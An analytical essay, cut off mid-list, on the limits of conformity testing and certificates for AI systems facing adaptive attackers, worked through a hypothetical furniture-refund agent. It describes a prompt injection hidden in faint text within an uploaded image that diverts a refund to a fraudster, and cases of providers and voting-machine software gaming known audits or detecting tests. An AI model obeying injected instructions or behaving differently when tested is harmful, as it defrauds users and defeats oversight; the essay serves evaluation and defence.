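# Can conformity testing certify AI systems against attackers who choose the untested conditions?

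## What conformity testing certifies, and what an attacker changes

In a conformity assessment, a manufacturer or an independent body shows that a product meets the requirements set by a law or standard. Toys, lifts and medical devices must undergo one before anyone may sell them in the European Union, and EU law extends this to some AI systems. *Conformity Assessment*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives the international definition as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". This can be done through testing or inspection, for example, and the assessment can also find that a product does not meet the requirements.

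The definition covers only "specified" requirements. An assessor checks a product against a list of requirements under chosen conditions, so a danger missing from the list does not affect the result. This works fairly well for most products because the people who write the lists have seen how such products fail. AI systems that deal with the public have a further problem, because some of the people who use them want them to fail and will look for a way to cause it.

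Suppose an online furniture retailer installs an AI agent, a system that can act as well as answer, to handle complaints. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order and can pay a refund. The retailer rents the underlying model from a large AI developer and hires a testing laboratory to check the finished agent. The laboratory sends it 2,000 typed messages. Most are ordinary complaints, but some imitate cheats who claim refunds for goods they never bought or ask for another customer's address. The agent handles every message correctly, and the laboratory issues a certificate. The retailer's chat window also has a button for attaching photographs, so that customers can show damage such as a broken table leg, but the laboratory never used it.

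### From requirement to market

In European product law, legislators write the requirements, usually in general terms. The European Commission then asks a recognised standards organisation (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to work out the technical detail. A standard produced in response to such a request is a harmonised standard, a term the European Parliament and Council defined in *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008).

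The European Union's *Conformity assessment*, an official guide for businesses, describes the manufacturer's duties. The manufacturer must analyse the product's risks, assess the product during design and production, and record the findings in a technical file. It remains responsible for the assessment even if another firm designs or builds the product. If it follows the harmonised standard, the authorities presume that the product meets the matching legal requirement, which is known as the presumption of conformity. It may choose a different technical solution, but must then explain in more detail how the product complies.

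For some products, the manufacturer may carry out the whole assessment itself. For others, the law requires a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to do conformity assessments. European Accreditation describes accreditation by a national accreditation body as the preferred way for a notified body to prove its competence. Once the product has passed, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU.

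The EU AI Act applies these procedures to high-risk uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications and scoring borrowers among them. A furniture shop's refund agent does not obviously belong in this category, so the retailer's certificate is a commercial document that it bought to reassure customers. The European Union's guide warns about a related practice, in which some certification bodies issue "voluntary certificates" for products outside their authorised field. These certificates have no legal force as proof of compliance.

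*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) splits any claim of robustness into two parts. "Robustness of what" is the aspect of performance that has to stay stable, and "robustness to what" is the set of disturbances under which it has to do so. The paper separates the two because loose definitions promise too much. For example, a technical report on neural networks that the European standards bodies have adopted describes robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its performance under any circumstances, but even a competent and honest laboratory cannot test them all.

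*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) concludes that evidence of robustness under one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type. In its example, a program that classifies images stays accurate when testers add random noise of a stated severity. That result supports a claim about noise of that severity, but blur, fog and changes of lighting need their own tests.

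In this form, the retailer's certificate would certify that this version of the agent, with these settings, refused refunds the retailer did not owe and kept other customers' addresses private when it received these 2,000 typed messages. That claim is true and useful, but it is much narrower than "the agent is safe against fraud", which is how the retailer's board will probably remember it.

### Certificates, audits and safety frameworks

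A product certificate concerns a system. Two other forms of assurance are common in AI, and people easily confuse them with product certificates because all three result in a document about safety.

In a third-party audit, an outside organisation examines a developer's systems or practices against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such audits for the companies that build the most capable models. It lists three possible criteria: the company's own policies, the applicable law, or the industry's best practice. The choice matters because a company can make claims so thin that confirming them has little value. The paper's example is a firm that says it thought about safety before it released a system. Even with demanding criteria, the claim is still about the developer's conduct. An auditor might confirm that the developer of the retailer's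 model ran every test it had announced, kept proper records and gave its safety staff a say in the release, and the model could still obey an instruction that somebody had hidden in a picture.

Much of the public believes that a clean financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors have a more limited mandate. Brundage and colleagues borrow the accountants' term for this misunderstanding, the "expectations gap", and there is no reason to think the gap will be smaller for AI.

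A safety framework is different again, because the developer writes it about itself. It sets out the developer's published rules for which risks it tests for, which safeguards it applies and when. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the typical framework as a set of if-then commitments, in which the developer takes stated measures if a model reaches a threshold fixed in advance. Several developers have added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models could help a novice make a biological weapon. A framework focused on such severe risks may not cover furniture refunds.

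An audit can use a safety framework as its criterion and test results as evidence, to which the auditor adds judgement. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a test yields observations of how a system behaved under particular conditions, whereas an auditor has to decide whether the evidence is adequate for the stated claim and state the limits of that decision. Someone who examined the retailer's certificate this way would soon have asked why the laboratory had left out the photographs.

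### Accidental failure and chosen failure

Engineers who certify a bridge account for wind, floods, rust and overloaded lorries. They can estimate the force of storms from past records, and approving the bridge does not change the storms it will face. A storm can hit the weakest joint only by chance, whereas an attacker can search for it by reading the plans and trying one joint after another, and can start the day after the inspection.

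The computer scientists Anderson and Needham gave the contrast between bad luck and a hostile opponent its best-known names in *Programming Satan's Computer*. A programmer who has to cope with bad luck is programming Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will, while one who faces a hostile opponent is programming Satan's computer, which gives wrong answers in the most damaging way at the most inconvenient moment. AI researchers similarly distinguish natural robustness, which concerns noise, wear and shifts in the data, from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate manipulation.

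Anderson and Needham describe a fault that criminals could exploit but that wear and tear would almost never have exposed. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep working at night while its main computers were busy, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, and the machine compared that PIN with the one the customer typed. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number beside it. A criminal with a card-writing machine changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money. He taught others to do the same. A scratched strip is very unlikely to turn one valid account number into another, so a test programme of dirty cards, power cuts and mistyped PINs could have run for years without revealing the fault.

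Suppose that one input in ten million makes the retailer's agent send a refund to the wrong person. If inputs arrive by chance and the agent handles a million of them a year, the retailer can expect one such error in a decade, which most firms would accept. But a fraudster who has found that input will send only that input. The laboratory can use sampling theory to calculate an upper limit on the accidental error rate from 2,000 error-free tests, but that limit doesn't apply to an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random.

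Attackers also tend to avoid whatever the designers have defended best. In the surveys of banking systems and utility meters that Anderson and Needham cite, the great majority of security failures came from blunders in design and management that somebody had noticed and exploited, and direct attacks on the encryption were rare. For example, customers with prepayment electricity meters bought a token at a shop and used it to load credit into the meter at home. The designers of one system protected the value stored in the token but forgot to protect the tariff code, so fraudsters could make tokens that set the price at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour and kept a meter running almost forever. A laboratory that had tried only to forge the value would have passed that system.

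Tests by people who are trying to break a system do find flaws, but it is hard to say what it means when they find none. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes for AI testing found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them. Some security writers nonetheless conclude that testing is close to useless here. Schneier, in *Security in the Real World*, says that no amount of beta testing will find a security flaw, which is too strong if taken literally. But he is right that one can watch an encryption product encrypt and decrypt a file and still have no idea whether it is secure.

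Not every system faces attackers. Tamponi and colleagues contrast self-driving cars, which need protection against deliberate manipulation, with a model that an epidemiologist uses to forecast the spread of a virus, where such protection may not matter. The retailer's agent is clearly closer to the self-driving car, because it pays out money to strangers.

### The attack through the photograph button

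Some weeks after the laboratory issues its certificate, a fraudster posts a "damage claim form" on a consumer forum as an image file. In pale grey letters along the lower edge, the fraudster has added a note telling the agent that the customer has changed banks and that the refund should go to the account given there. An honest customer fills in the form, attaches it to her complaint and asks for her money. The model processes the words in the image along with the rest of its input, and the agent pays the fraudster, although nothing in the certificate was false.

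The image came in through a channel the laboratory had not tested. A channel is any route by which input or influence reaches a system, such as an interface, a file type, a language or a connected tool. The channels of the retailer's agent are typed text, attached images, the notes in the order database, and each language customers write in.

The trick is a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material a model reads that turn it against its user's wishes. A jailbreak is instead an input by which a user gets a model to produce something its safeguards should make it refuse. For example, a customer who gets the agent to reveal a staff discount code by pretending to write a play about a shop has jailbroken it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the intentions of the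 model's designer, usually to obtain content that could harm the public, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user, whose private data, files or money are at stake. The customer with the claim form did nothing wrong but lost money. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that the success rate of such attacks reaches about 50% when attackers get ten attempts.

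The laboratory's 2,000 messages were a fixed test suite, a set of inputs chosen before the test and applied in the same way to every system. A fixed suite makes results repeatable and lets a buyer compare two products. The usual alternative is a red-team test, in which people or programs play the attacker and choose their own methods. A red-teamer with enough time might well have tried the photograph button, but if her contract had confined her to typed messages, she would have missed it for the same reason as the laboratory.

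Real fraudsters have no such contract, and they learn. If the retailer starts to screen images for bank details, the next instruction may arrive in a file name or a scanned invoice. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes method until something works. Nasr and colleagues argue that only tests against such attackers, with ample computing power, can support a convincing claim of robustness. They count a defence as robust only if no adaptive attack breaks it, and they explicitly leave aside how hard it is to break. For a retailer the difficulty matters too, since few thieves will do a month of expert work to steal the price of a table. Much therefore depends on the threat model, the assumptions a tester makes about what the attacker knows and can do, and the laboratory assumed an attacker who could only type.

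The lost refund raises three questions that also apply outside furniture retail. Can any test support the claim that a system withstands attackers who can choose the conditions the testers left out? Do rules that require red-team tests work better than rules that rely on fixed test suites? And when harm comes through an untested channel, who is responsible: the model's developer, the retailer that deployed it, or the laboratory that signed the certificate?

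## How the scope of an assessment leaves channels untested

The laboratory in the furniture retailer's case missed the photograph button when the scope of the assessment was written, before it had sent any messages. The scope states which version, configuration, channels and threats the assessment covers.

Security evaluators call the document that sets these limits a security target. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a first working draft of an international standard for testing face, voice and fingerprint systems, gives a typical outline in which the writer describes the product, its intended use, surroundings and typical users, then the assets to protect, the threats and the defences against them. The writer can leave out a channel at any of these points, often unintentionally.

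### Where a channel drops out

A developer starts with the intended purpose. Tamponi and colleagues break a use case down into the application domain, the task and the operating conditions, and argue that these help determine which disturbances an assessor should test. But people tend to write a purpose with honest users in mind. "The agent answers complaints about orders" is a fair description of the retailer's agent, but it doesn't mention photographs.

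A system's stated purpose can also be narrower than its abilities. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two language models in ten languages. One developer officially supported several of these languages. The other listed only English, although its model could also work in other languages. An assessor who relied on the second developer's list would have tested only English, even though the model would also answer people who wrote in Korean.

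The next decision is which version to test, with which settings and on which equipment. Test set-ups are often simpler than real ones. In a deployed product, the company's standing instructions normally reach the model separately from the user's message, but Vij and colleagues combined the two in their prompt-injection tests and list this as a limitation. When the US Department of Homeland Security tested software that checks faces over a phone, error rates varied significantly with the type of smartphone, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. A laboratory's results may therefore not hold for phones it didn't test.

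The list of interfaces to be tested can also be incomplete. The retailer's button was left out through ordinary oversight, because the people who built the website knew about it but the people who ordered the certificate didn't think of it. In other cases the reason is money, since each extra channel repeats much of the work. The full English set that Vij and colleagues used had 699 prompts, and the Canadian team translated 148 of them into Cantonese. Machine translation kept drifting into Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct it heavily. That much labour makes a smaller set understandable, but the 148 prompts included no jailbreaks, the category in which the models did worst elsewhere.

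The developer probably has the most influence over the list of threats. Under the ISO/IEC draft, the developer may write the security target itself and give it to the evaluator, who must check that it takes account of every existing threat to the product. This check is a safeguard, but it is easier to judge the threats on a list than to notice a missing one, and the company that wrote the list wants to pass. An evaluation at the draft's middle level also gets only 25 person-days to cover writing the security target, preparing the attacks, testing and reporting.

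Finally, the assessment relies on assumptions about the system's surroundings. Evaluators who follow the draft may treat an attack as impractical if a guard stands beside the user and checks carefully. That is reasonable in a bank branch, but customers will have no guard beside them if the bank later offers the same software for use at home. The retailer's laboratory could have made a similar mistake by assuming that only staff write to the order database, when customers fill in the delivery instructions field.

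### Face verification and the space behind the camera

In remote face verification, the scope of a standard excluded a channel that criminals then used. A bank that opens accounts online asks the applicant for a picture of a passport and a selfie or short video, and software compares the faces. A thief can hold a printed photograph of the victim up to the camera, show the victim's face on a tablet, or wear a mask. Specialists call this a presentation attack. Using software to detect it is called presentation attack detection, or more commonly liveness detection.

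ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing presentation attack detection software. According to the scope text in BSI's *Biometric presentation attack detection testing and reporting*, the standard covers attacks at the capture device during presentation. It excludes all other attacks and any assessment of the security of the system as a whole.

Inside that boundary, official bodies have tested a good deal. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers for NIST, using about 20,000 attack attempts of nine kinds and 21,000 genuine images. In one measure, they set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly rejected 1% of the genuine images, then counted the attacks it missed. When the attacker was trying to pass for someone else, four algorithms caught every still image of a printed or on-screen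 photograph, and one caught every silicone mask. The best algorithm missed 7% and 13% of the attacks of two other kinds, which were left unnamed because few developers' algorithms could detect them.

Detection of even the easy attacks depended on how the image was framed. Error rates rose for all the algorithms when Ngan and colleagues zoomed in until the image no longer showed the attacker's hands or the edge of the photograph or tablet.

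Products also vary widely. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers a later round of Homeland Security tests, with results reported in March 2026. Twelve of the systems were passive, meaning they analyse the image without asking the user to do anything. Only one of these, which missed 1.7% of attacks, stayed within the department's limit. Three of the six active systems, which ask the user to do something such as turn their head, also stayed within it.

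None of these figures concerns an attacker who bypasses the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a false image or video into the data stream between the camera and the software, which receives the forgery as if the camera had just recorded it. This is possible because the camera belongs to the applicant, who may be the thief. Ngan and colleagues state that they did not evaluate such attacks. NIST based its test on the ISO standard, as Biometric Update's *NIST plans new biometrics test for presentation attack detection systems* explains, so the test has the same limit as the standard. A bank that saw "missed none" in the results could easily have taken it for the product's overall record.

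Good defences at the camera may have pushed attackers to inject images behind it. Kévin Carta, who directs a testing laboratory, argues in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that the best detectors easily recognise a face on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass them. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* goes further and says fraudsters have replaced the old method with injection. A shift towards injection is plausible, but its size is uncertain because both accounts come from within the industry and no official body appears to have published error rates for injection attacks comparable to NIST's.

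CEN approved a technical specification for injection testing, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), on 13 October 2024 and published it in November, with an initial validity of three years. Its introduction refers to nine points where someone can attack a biometric system and notes that the ISO/IEC 30107 series covers only the first.

National standards bodies voted on an international project between 1 October and 24 December, according to ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). Because the subject lay between biometrics and information security, ISO convened a group from both committees, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. The group's first draft is dated April 2025, and Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS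 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication year.

Some rules already require the new test. An EU regulation published on EUR-Lex makes an ETSI standard the reference for checking the identity of people who receive a qualified certificate, which supports electronic signatures with special legal standing. For the stricter of its levels of identity checking, the standard requires an accredited laboratory to test injection defences at CEN's highest level by the end of 2026, according to a passage quoted by the vendor Keyless. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* adds that credentials for the EU's digital identity wallets also need this level, along with an equivalent assessment for presentation attacks.

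CEN's specification covers only the second of the nine points of attack, and it also excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), keeps the same exclusions. Excluding cryptography is awkward because, according to the ISO/IEC draft, an application cannot be sure that its data came from a trusted camera, so defences against the act of injection usually depend on cryptography. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, similarly excludes conventional cybersecurity. A face verification product could pass the tests at the camera and behind it without either laboratory examining how well the developer built the encryption between those two points.

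### The same models in ten languages

In a language model, the untested channel can be as ordinary as the language a customer types in. In June 2025, Vij and colleagues first published the results of a joint exercise by government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union, led by Singapore. The participants tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Human reviewers decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

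The average share of acceptable answers was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, and every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. The models did worse on jailbreaks, a category that included prompt injections. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to these prompts only about half the time.

No language reliably stood in for the rest, so an assessor can't rely on testing in English and subtracting a safety margin for other languages. On questions about private information, English lost its lead, scoring about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below it for the other.

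A laboratory that adds a language to the scope also has to check that its grading works in that language. Laboratories often save labour by having a second model grade the answers. In the joint exercise, this automatic judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content anyway, and the judge had passed the answer. A laboratory that relied on the judge alone could have listed Japanese as tested and still missed many of the failures in Japanese.

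These numbers are only indicative, because the team ran each language once for the published results, had few reviewers for most languages and worked with imperfect translations. Newer models have long since overtaken both of the ones it tested, but the weakness seems to have lasted. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes emerging evidence that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in languages with little training data and in prompts that mix languages. Its main example is the same joint exercise, so it adds little independent measurement, though developers have no obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in their own products.

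### What an honest scope would contain

The scope of an assessment should start from an inventory of channels based on the software rather than the product description. For a language model, this is a fairly well-defined job. An engineer traces everything that can end up in the model's input, such as messages, files, database fields, web pages and the replies of connected tools. At the retailer, that would have turned up the photographs within an hour or so, and the delivery instructions soon afterwards.

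The certificate would then list the untested channels. Evaluators who follow the ISO/IEC draft must already include a similar summary in their report, showing which security functions they analysed and which they did not. But the developer may keep the report private, and a customer may see only the word "pass". Customers would be more likely to see a list on the certificate itself.

A list alone protects nobody, since it also tells an attacker where to look. It needs a rule that an untested channel stays closed or works only under restrictions until someone has tested it. If the laboratory's 2,000 messages were all in English, the retailer's list might look like this:

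| Channel | What the laboratory tested | Rule until someone tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Typed messages in English | 2,000 messages | Already open, within the limits of the test |
| Typed messages in other languages | Nothing | Staff answer them |
| Photographs | Nothing | Staff look at them, and the model never receives them |
| Free text in the order database | Nothing | The agent reads only the order number, date and price |

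Closing a channel has drawbacks. Photographs of broken table legs settle honest complaints quickly, and the retailer may not want to pay staff to look at them. It could instead keep letting customers upload photographs but allow the agent to send refunds only to the card that paid for the furniture. That would have stopped the theft in the example without anyone having to detect the hidden note. The retailer could also pay for the missing test. Each option requires someone to make a decision about the photographs, which nobody did the first time.

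A bank that verifies faces remotely cannot close the camera channel without giving up the service, but it can restrict the channel. According to the ISO/IEC draft, injection is harder on a phone than on a computer. The bank could therefore require its mobile app and send applicants who use a web browser to a branch, though it would lose some customers.

### Channels nobody has thought of

Few of the failures above involved a channel nobody had thought of, though an inventory cannot list such a channel and a clever attacker will look for one. The retailer built the photograph button itself. The ISO/IEC draft credits its diagram of the points of attack to a 2001 article by Ratha, Connell and Bolle, so engineers had marked the space behind the camera some 23 years before CEN published a way to test it. French, German and Spanish security agencies had also recognised that injection was feasible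 before CEN acted. An inventory would have included injection long before 2024, and the banks would at least have known that no standard test covered it.

The rule about closed channels also gives some protection against attacks nobody predicted, because an agent that accepts only the inputs on the list will reject any unlisted file type.

The objection is stronger for the inputs sent along an open channel, because an inventory limits the number of routes into a system but does little to limit the variety of inputs an attacker can send. Frontier Model Forum lists attacks that switch between languages within a prompt or write one language in the script of another, and an "English only" rule depends on a filter that an attacker can try to fool. Evaluators can also list a channel, test it and still miss a flaw, as they did for years with Infineon's security chips.

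Evaluators need permission to go beyond the developer's list, and the ISO/IEC draft gives them some. At the middle level, they must try at least ten kinds of forged sample and two ways of injecting them, including some that the security target does not directly list. At the highest level, they must try at least fifteen kinds and three ways. All of these attacks still enter at the same point, just behind the camera.

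## What a clean test result proves

After settling the scope, the laboratory tested the retailer's agent on 2,000 messages and found no failures. The agent's true failure rate could still be above zero, because an agent that fails once in a million messages would almost certainly pass the same test. But an agent that fails once in a hundred messages would almost certainly fail it, so a clean result sets an upper limit on the failure rate.

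### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails on a share p of all messages, and the laboratory draws n test messages independently. Each message passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For the retailer, 3/2,000 is 0.15%, or about one message in 670.

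Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, describes it as a regulatory requirement when a side effect of interest never appears in a drug's trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to AI tests, where a second model often grades the results. If the grader detects a share d of the failures, the limit rises to 3/(d × n). A grader that detects four failures in five would raise the retailer's limit from 0.15% to 0.19%, a tolerable increase.

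Dependence between the tests can weaken the result more. Test writers tend to produce many variants of a few templates, and an agent that handles one variant will probably handle the next. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the retailer's laboratory wrote 80 templates with 25 variants each, and ρ was 0.1, its 2,000 messages were worth about 590 independent ones and the limit was about 0.5%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but counting correlated messages as independent certainly makes the limit too low.

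The remaining condition is that inputs are drawn in the same way as the test inputs. An attacker breaks this condition by choosing his own inputs, so the limit does not apply to them.

### The average and the worst channel

Failure rates usually differ from channel to channel. If channel 1 supplies a share w₁ of the test inputs and fails at rate p₁, channel 2 supplies w₂ and fails at p₂, and so on, the test estimates the weighted average w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …. The attacker can ignore the weights and use the channel with the highest failure rate.

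Suppose the laboratory draws 3,000 tests from a pool in which one input in 10,000 is a scanned invoice. The agent fails on half of the scanned invoices and on nothing else. Its average failure rate is then 0.5/10,000, or one in 20,000, and the probability that all 3,000 tests come back clean is (1 − 0.00005)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The laboratory then reports an upper limit of 0.1% on the average failure rate, which is correct because the true average is twenty times lower. But a fraudster who sends only scanned invoices succeeds on half of the attempts, on average, and has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

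The laboratory would need about 60,000 tests of this kind for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the pool contains no scanned invoices, just as the retailer's test included no photographs, no number of tests will reveal the fault.

Testing each channel separately works much better. Ten scanned invoices would have exposed this fault with probability 99.9%. If the laboratory divides its 3,000 tests equally among ten channels and every test passes, it can say with 95% confidence that no channel fails more than 1% of the time, because a channel with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 of its tests less than 5% of the time. This limit is more useful against an attacker than the 0.1% limit, even though it is higher, because it applies to the worst channel.

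But the same problem arises within each channel. By testing three hundred ordinary photographs of broken furniture, the laboratory learns how the system handles ordinary photographs, but the fraudster's photograph had pale grey writing along the edge. The laboratory can add a category for pictures with writing, then one for faint writing, but it can't create one for every possible picture. Someone eventually has to decide which differences matter, and sampling theory doesn't help with that decision.

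Some faults are practically impossible to find by sampling. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) describes how malicious software in a voting machine could wait for an input that no sensible tester would enter. The standard example is a write-in vote for Mickey Mouse, but real voters do cast those, so an attacker would need a more obscure input.

Kaur argues that a clean test result gives no upper bound on harm after release unless the tester has reason to believe that the test inputs resemble the inputs after release. Otherwise, all the harmful behaviour could lie in a region that the test inputs almost never reach and the inputs after release almost always do. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. That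 comparison covers only ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, so the difference between test prompts and real attacks, which matters most here, is unknown.

Better extrapolation doesn't remove the problem either. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for estimating, from a small evaluation, how often rare failures will occur over billions of queries. The paper expresses hope that, for many kinds of risk, past queries will represent future ones. That is a fair assumption about customers with broken tables, but not about a fraudster who has just thought of a new trick.

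### The evidential ceiling

A regulator often wants to know how much a clean result should change her opinion of a system, which the rule of three doesn't tell her. Kaur compares two hypotheses. In one, the model is risky and gives a harmful answer to a share p of the test prompts. In the other, it is acceptable and does so at a lower rate, rp. With r = 0.5, the acceptable model does harm half as often. Dividing the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second gives

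Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

and the regulator multiplies her odds that the model is risky by Λ.

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If the risky model would fail on 1% of them, Λ is 0.07, and a clean result moves a regulator from even odds to about 14 to 1 that the model is acceptable. If the risky model would fail on only 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and her odds move to 1.3 to 1, which barely justifies testing. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift that a single result can produce within a given testing budget. Rescoring or regrouping the same answers can't raise this ceiling, because it adds no information about the model.

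Turning the formula round gives the number of prompts needed to multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ, which is about −ln τ/(p(1 − r)). The required number grows tenfold each time the harm becomes ten times rarer:

| Harm rate of the risky model | Chance that it passes 520 prompts cleanly | Prompts needed to hold that chance below 5% | Prompts needed to cut the odds of risk tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
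| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts. On that assumption, a clean result cannot halve the odds of risk if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. It is unknown whether help with biological weapons, for example, is that rare, and Kaur doesn't claim that it is.

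The choice of τ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. The regulator then needs to cut the odds that the model is unsafe a hundredfold, which takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%.

Kaur then checked eight widely used test suites, with 250 to 2,100 items each, against these numbers. Seven of the eight are large enough that a model that does harm 1% of the time would pass cleanly less than 5% of the time. None is large enough to do the same for a harm rate of 0.1%. Detecting a difference between two models' harm rates is harder than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. If one model does harm 1% of the time and another half as often, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference.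 An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

This audit establishes less than it seems to, because Kaur takes only the size of each suite and assumes the harm rates. One of the eight suites measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz. The results show what claims suites of these sizes could support if their prompts were good.

Kaur also responds to critics who think such tests are nearly worthless, pointing out that at a 1% harm rate a clean AdvBench result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This comparison is less striking than it looks, because a risky model would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts at that rate, so even a result with one failure favours the acceptable hypothesis. The table is stronger evidence against the critics.

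The same formula covers attackers who adapt, provided that the tester counts trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. The strength of the evidence depends on how often her whole campaign would succeed against a risky model and how often against an acceptable one. If those probabilities are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is risky ninefold, as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If they are 90% and 85%, a failed campaign cuts the odds only by a third. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations. Real ones are scarce because a laboratory has to measure the first by running the campaign against a model with a known weakness. Laboratories often have such models, but almost none report the result. The retailer could measure it cheaply by planting a weakness in a copy of its agent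 and seeing whether the expert finds it.

### Secret tests and random choice

A developer who knows the test in advance can prepare for it without making the system safer. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public Ad Library for scam advertisements. Meta tracked the names and keywords they used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what came up in Japan, which was cheaper than screening all its advertisements.

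Cheating on a known test can take very little effort. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit that checks whether a model favours one of two groups by asking it 400 questions, half about each group. A provider can hide one percentage point of bias by changing only two answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves more generally that if a platform knows what the auditor expects an honest model to look like, it can always present a model that appears both honest and fair, as long as such a model exists.

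An auditor can address this by secretly choosing at random which channels to test. Suppose a system has k channels, the auditor tests m of them, and the developer has left one unguarded. If testing a channel always exposes the gap, the auditor catches the developer with probability m/k. The retailer's agent in the previous section's table has four channels, so a laboratory that picked two at random would have had a 50% chance of testing the photographs.

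The developer doesn't know which channels the auditor will pick, so it has a reason to guard all of them. It gains by leaving one open only if the saving exceeds the penalty multiplied by m/k, the fraction of channels audited. Real inspections also miss some faults, which lowers the chance of detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices 80% of the faults in those he checks. He has a 32% chance of catching a given fault in one year and a 69% chance over three.

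An attacker who comes later can try all k channels, usually without penalty for a wrong guess. If the auditor had a 50% chance of finding the open channel, there is a 50% chance that it is still open for the attacker. The threat of a random test also doesn't deter a developer who has forgotten a channel, because the developer never decided to leave it open. The test may still find the gap, but only if the channel is on the list from which the auditor draws.

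Godinot and colleagues have a more refined way to hide a test. The provider must answer a much larger set of questions, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method to retrieve some of the answers without revealing which. To fake the result, the provider then has to falsify many more answers and is more likely to be caught. Here too, the protection covers only the questions in the larger set.

Officials normally check a voting machine before an election with a small, predetermined set of votes. Malicious software can detect such a test because it involves far fewer votes than a real election, so a few jurisdictions have also run parallel tests on election day. In these, staff cast test votes on a machine and film themselves so that they can tell typing errors from altered votes.

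### An attacker who waits for the certificate

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves how much harm an attacker can do by waiting. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- While the attacker holds back, everything the evaluator sees looks exactly as it would without an attacker.
- The attacker can tell when the system has received its certificate.
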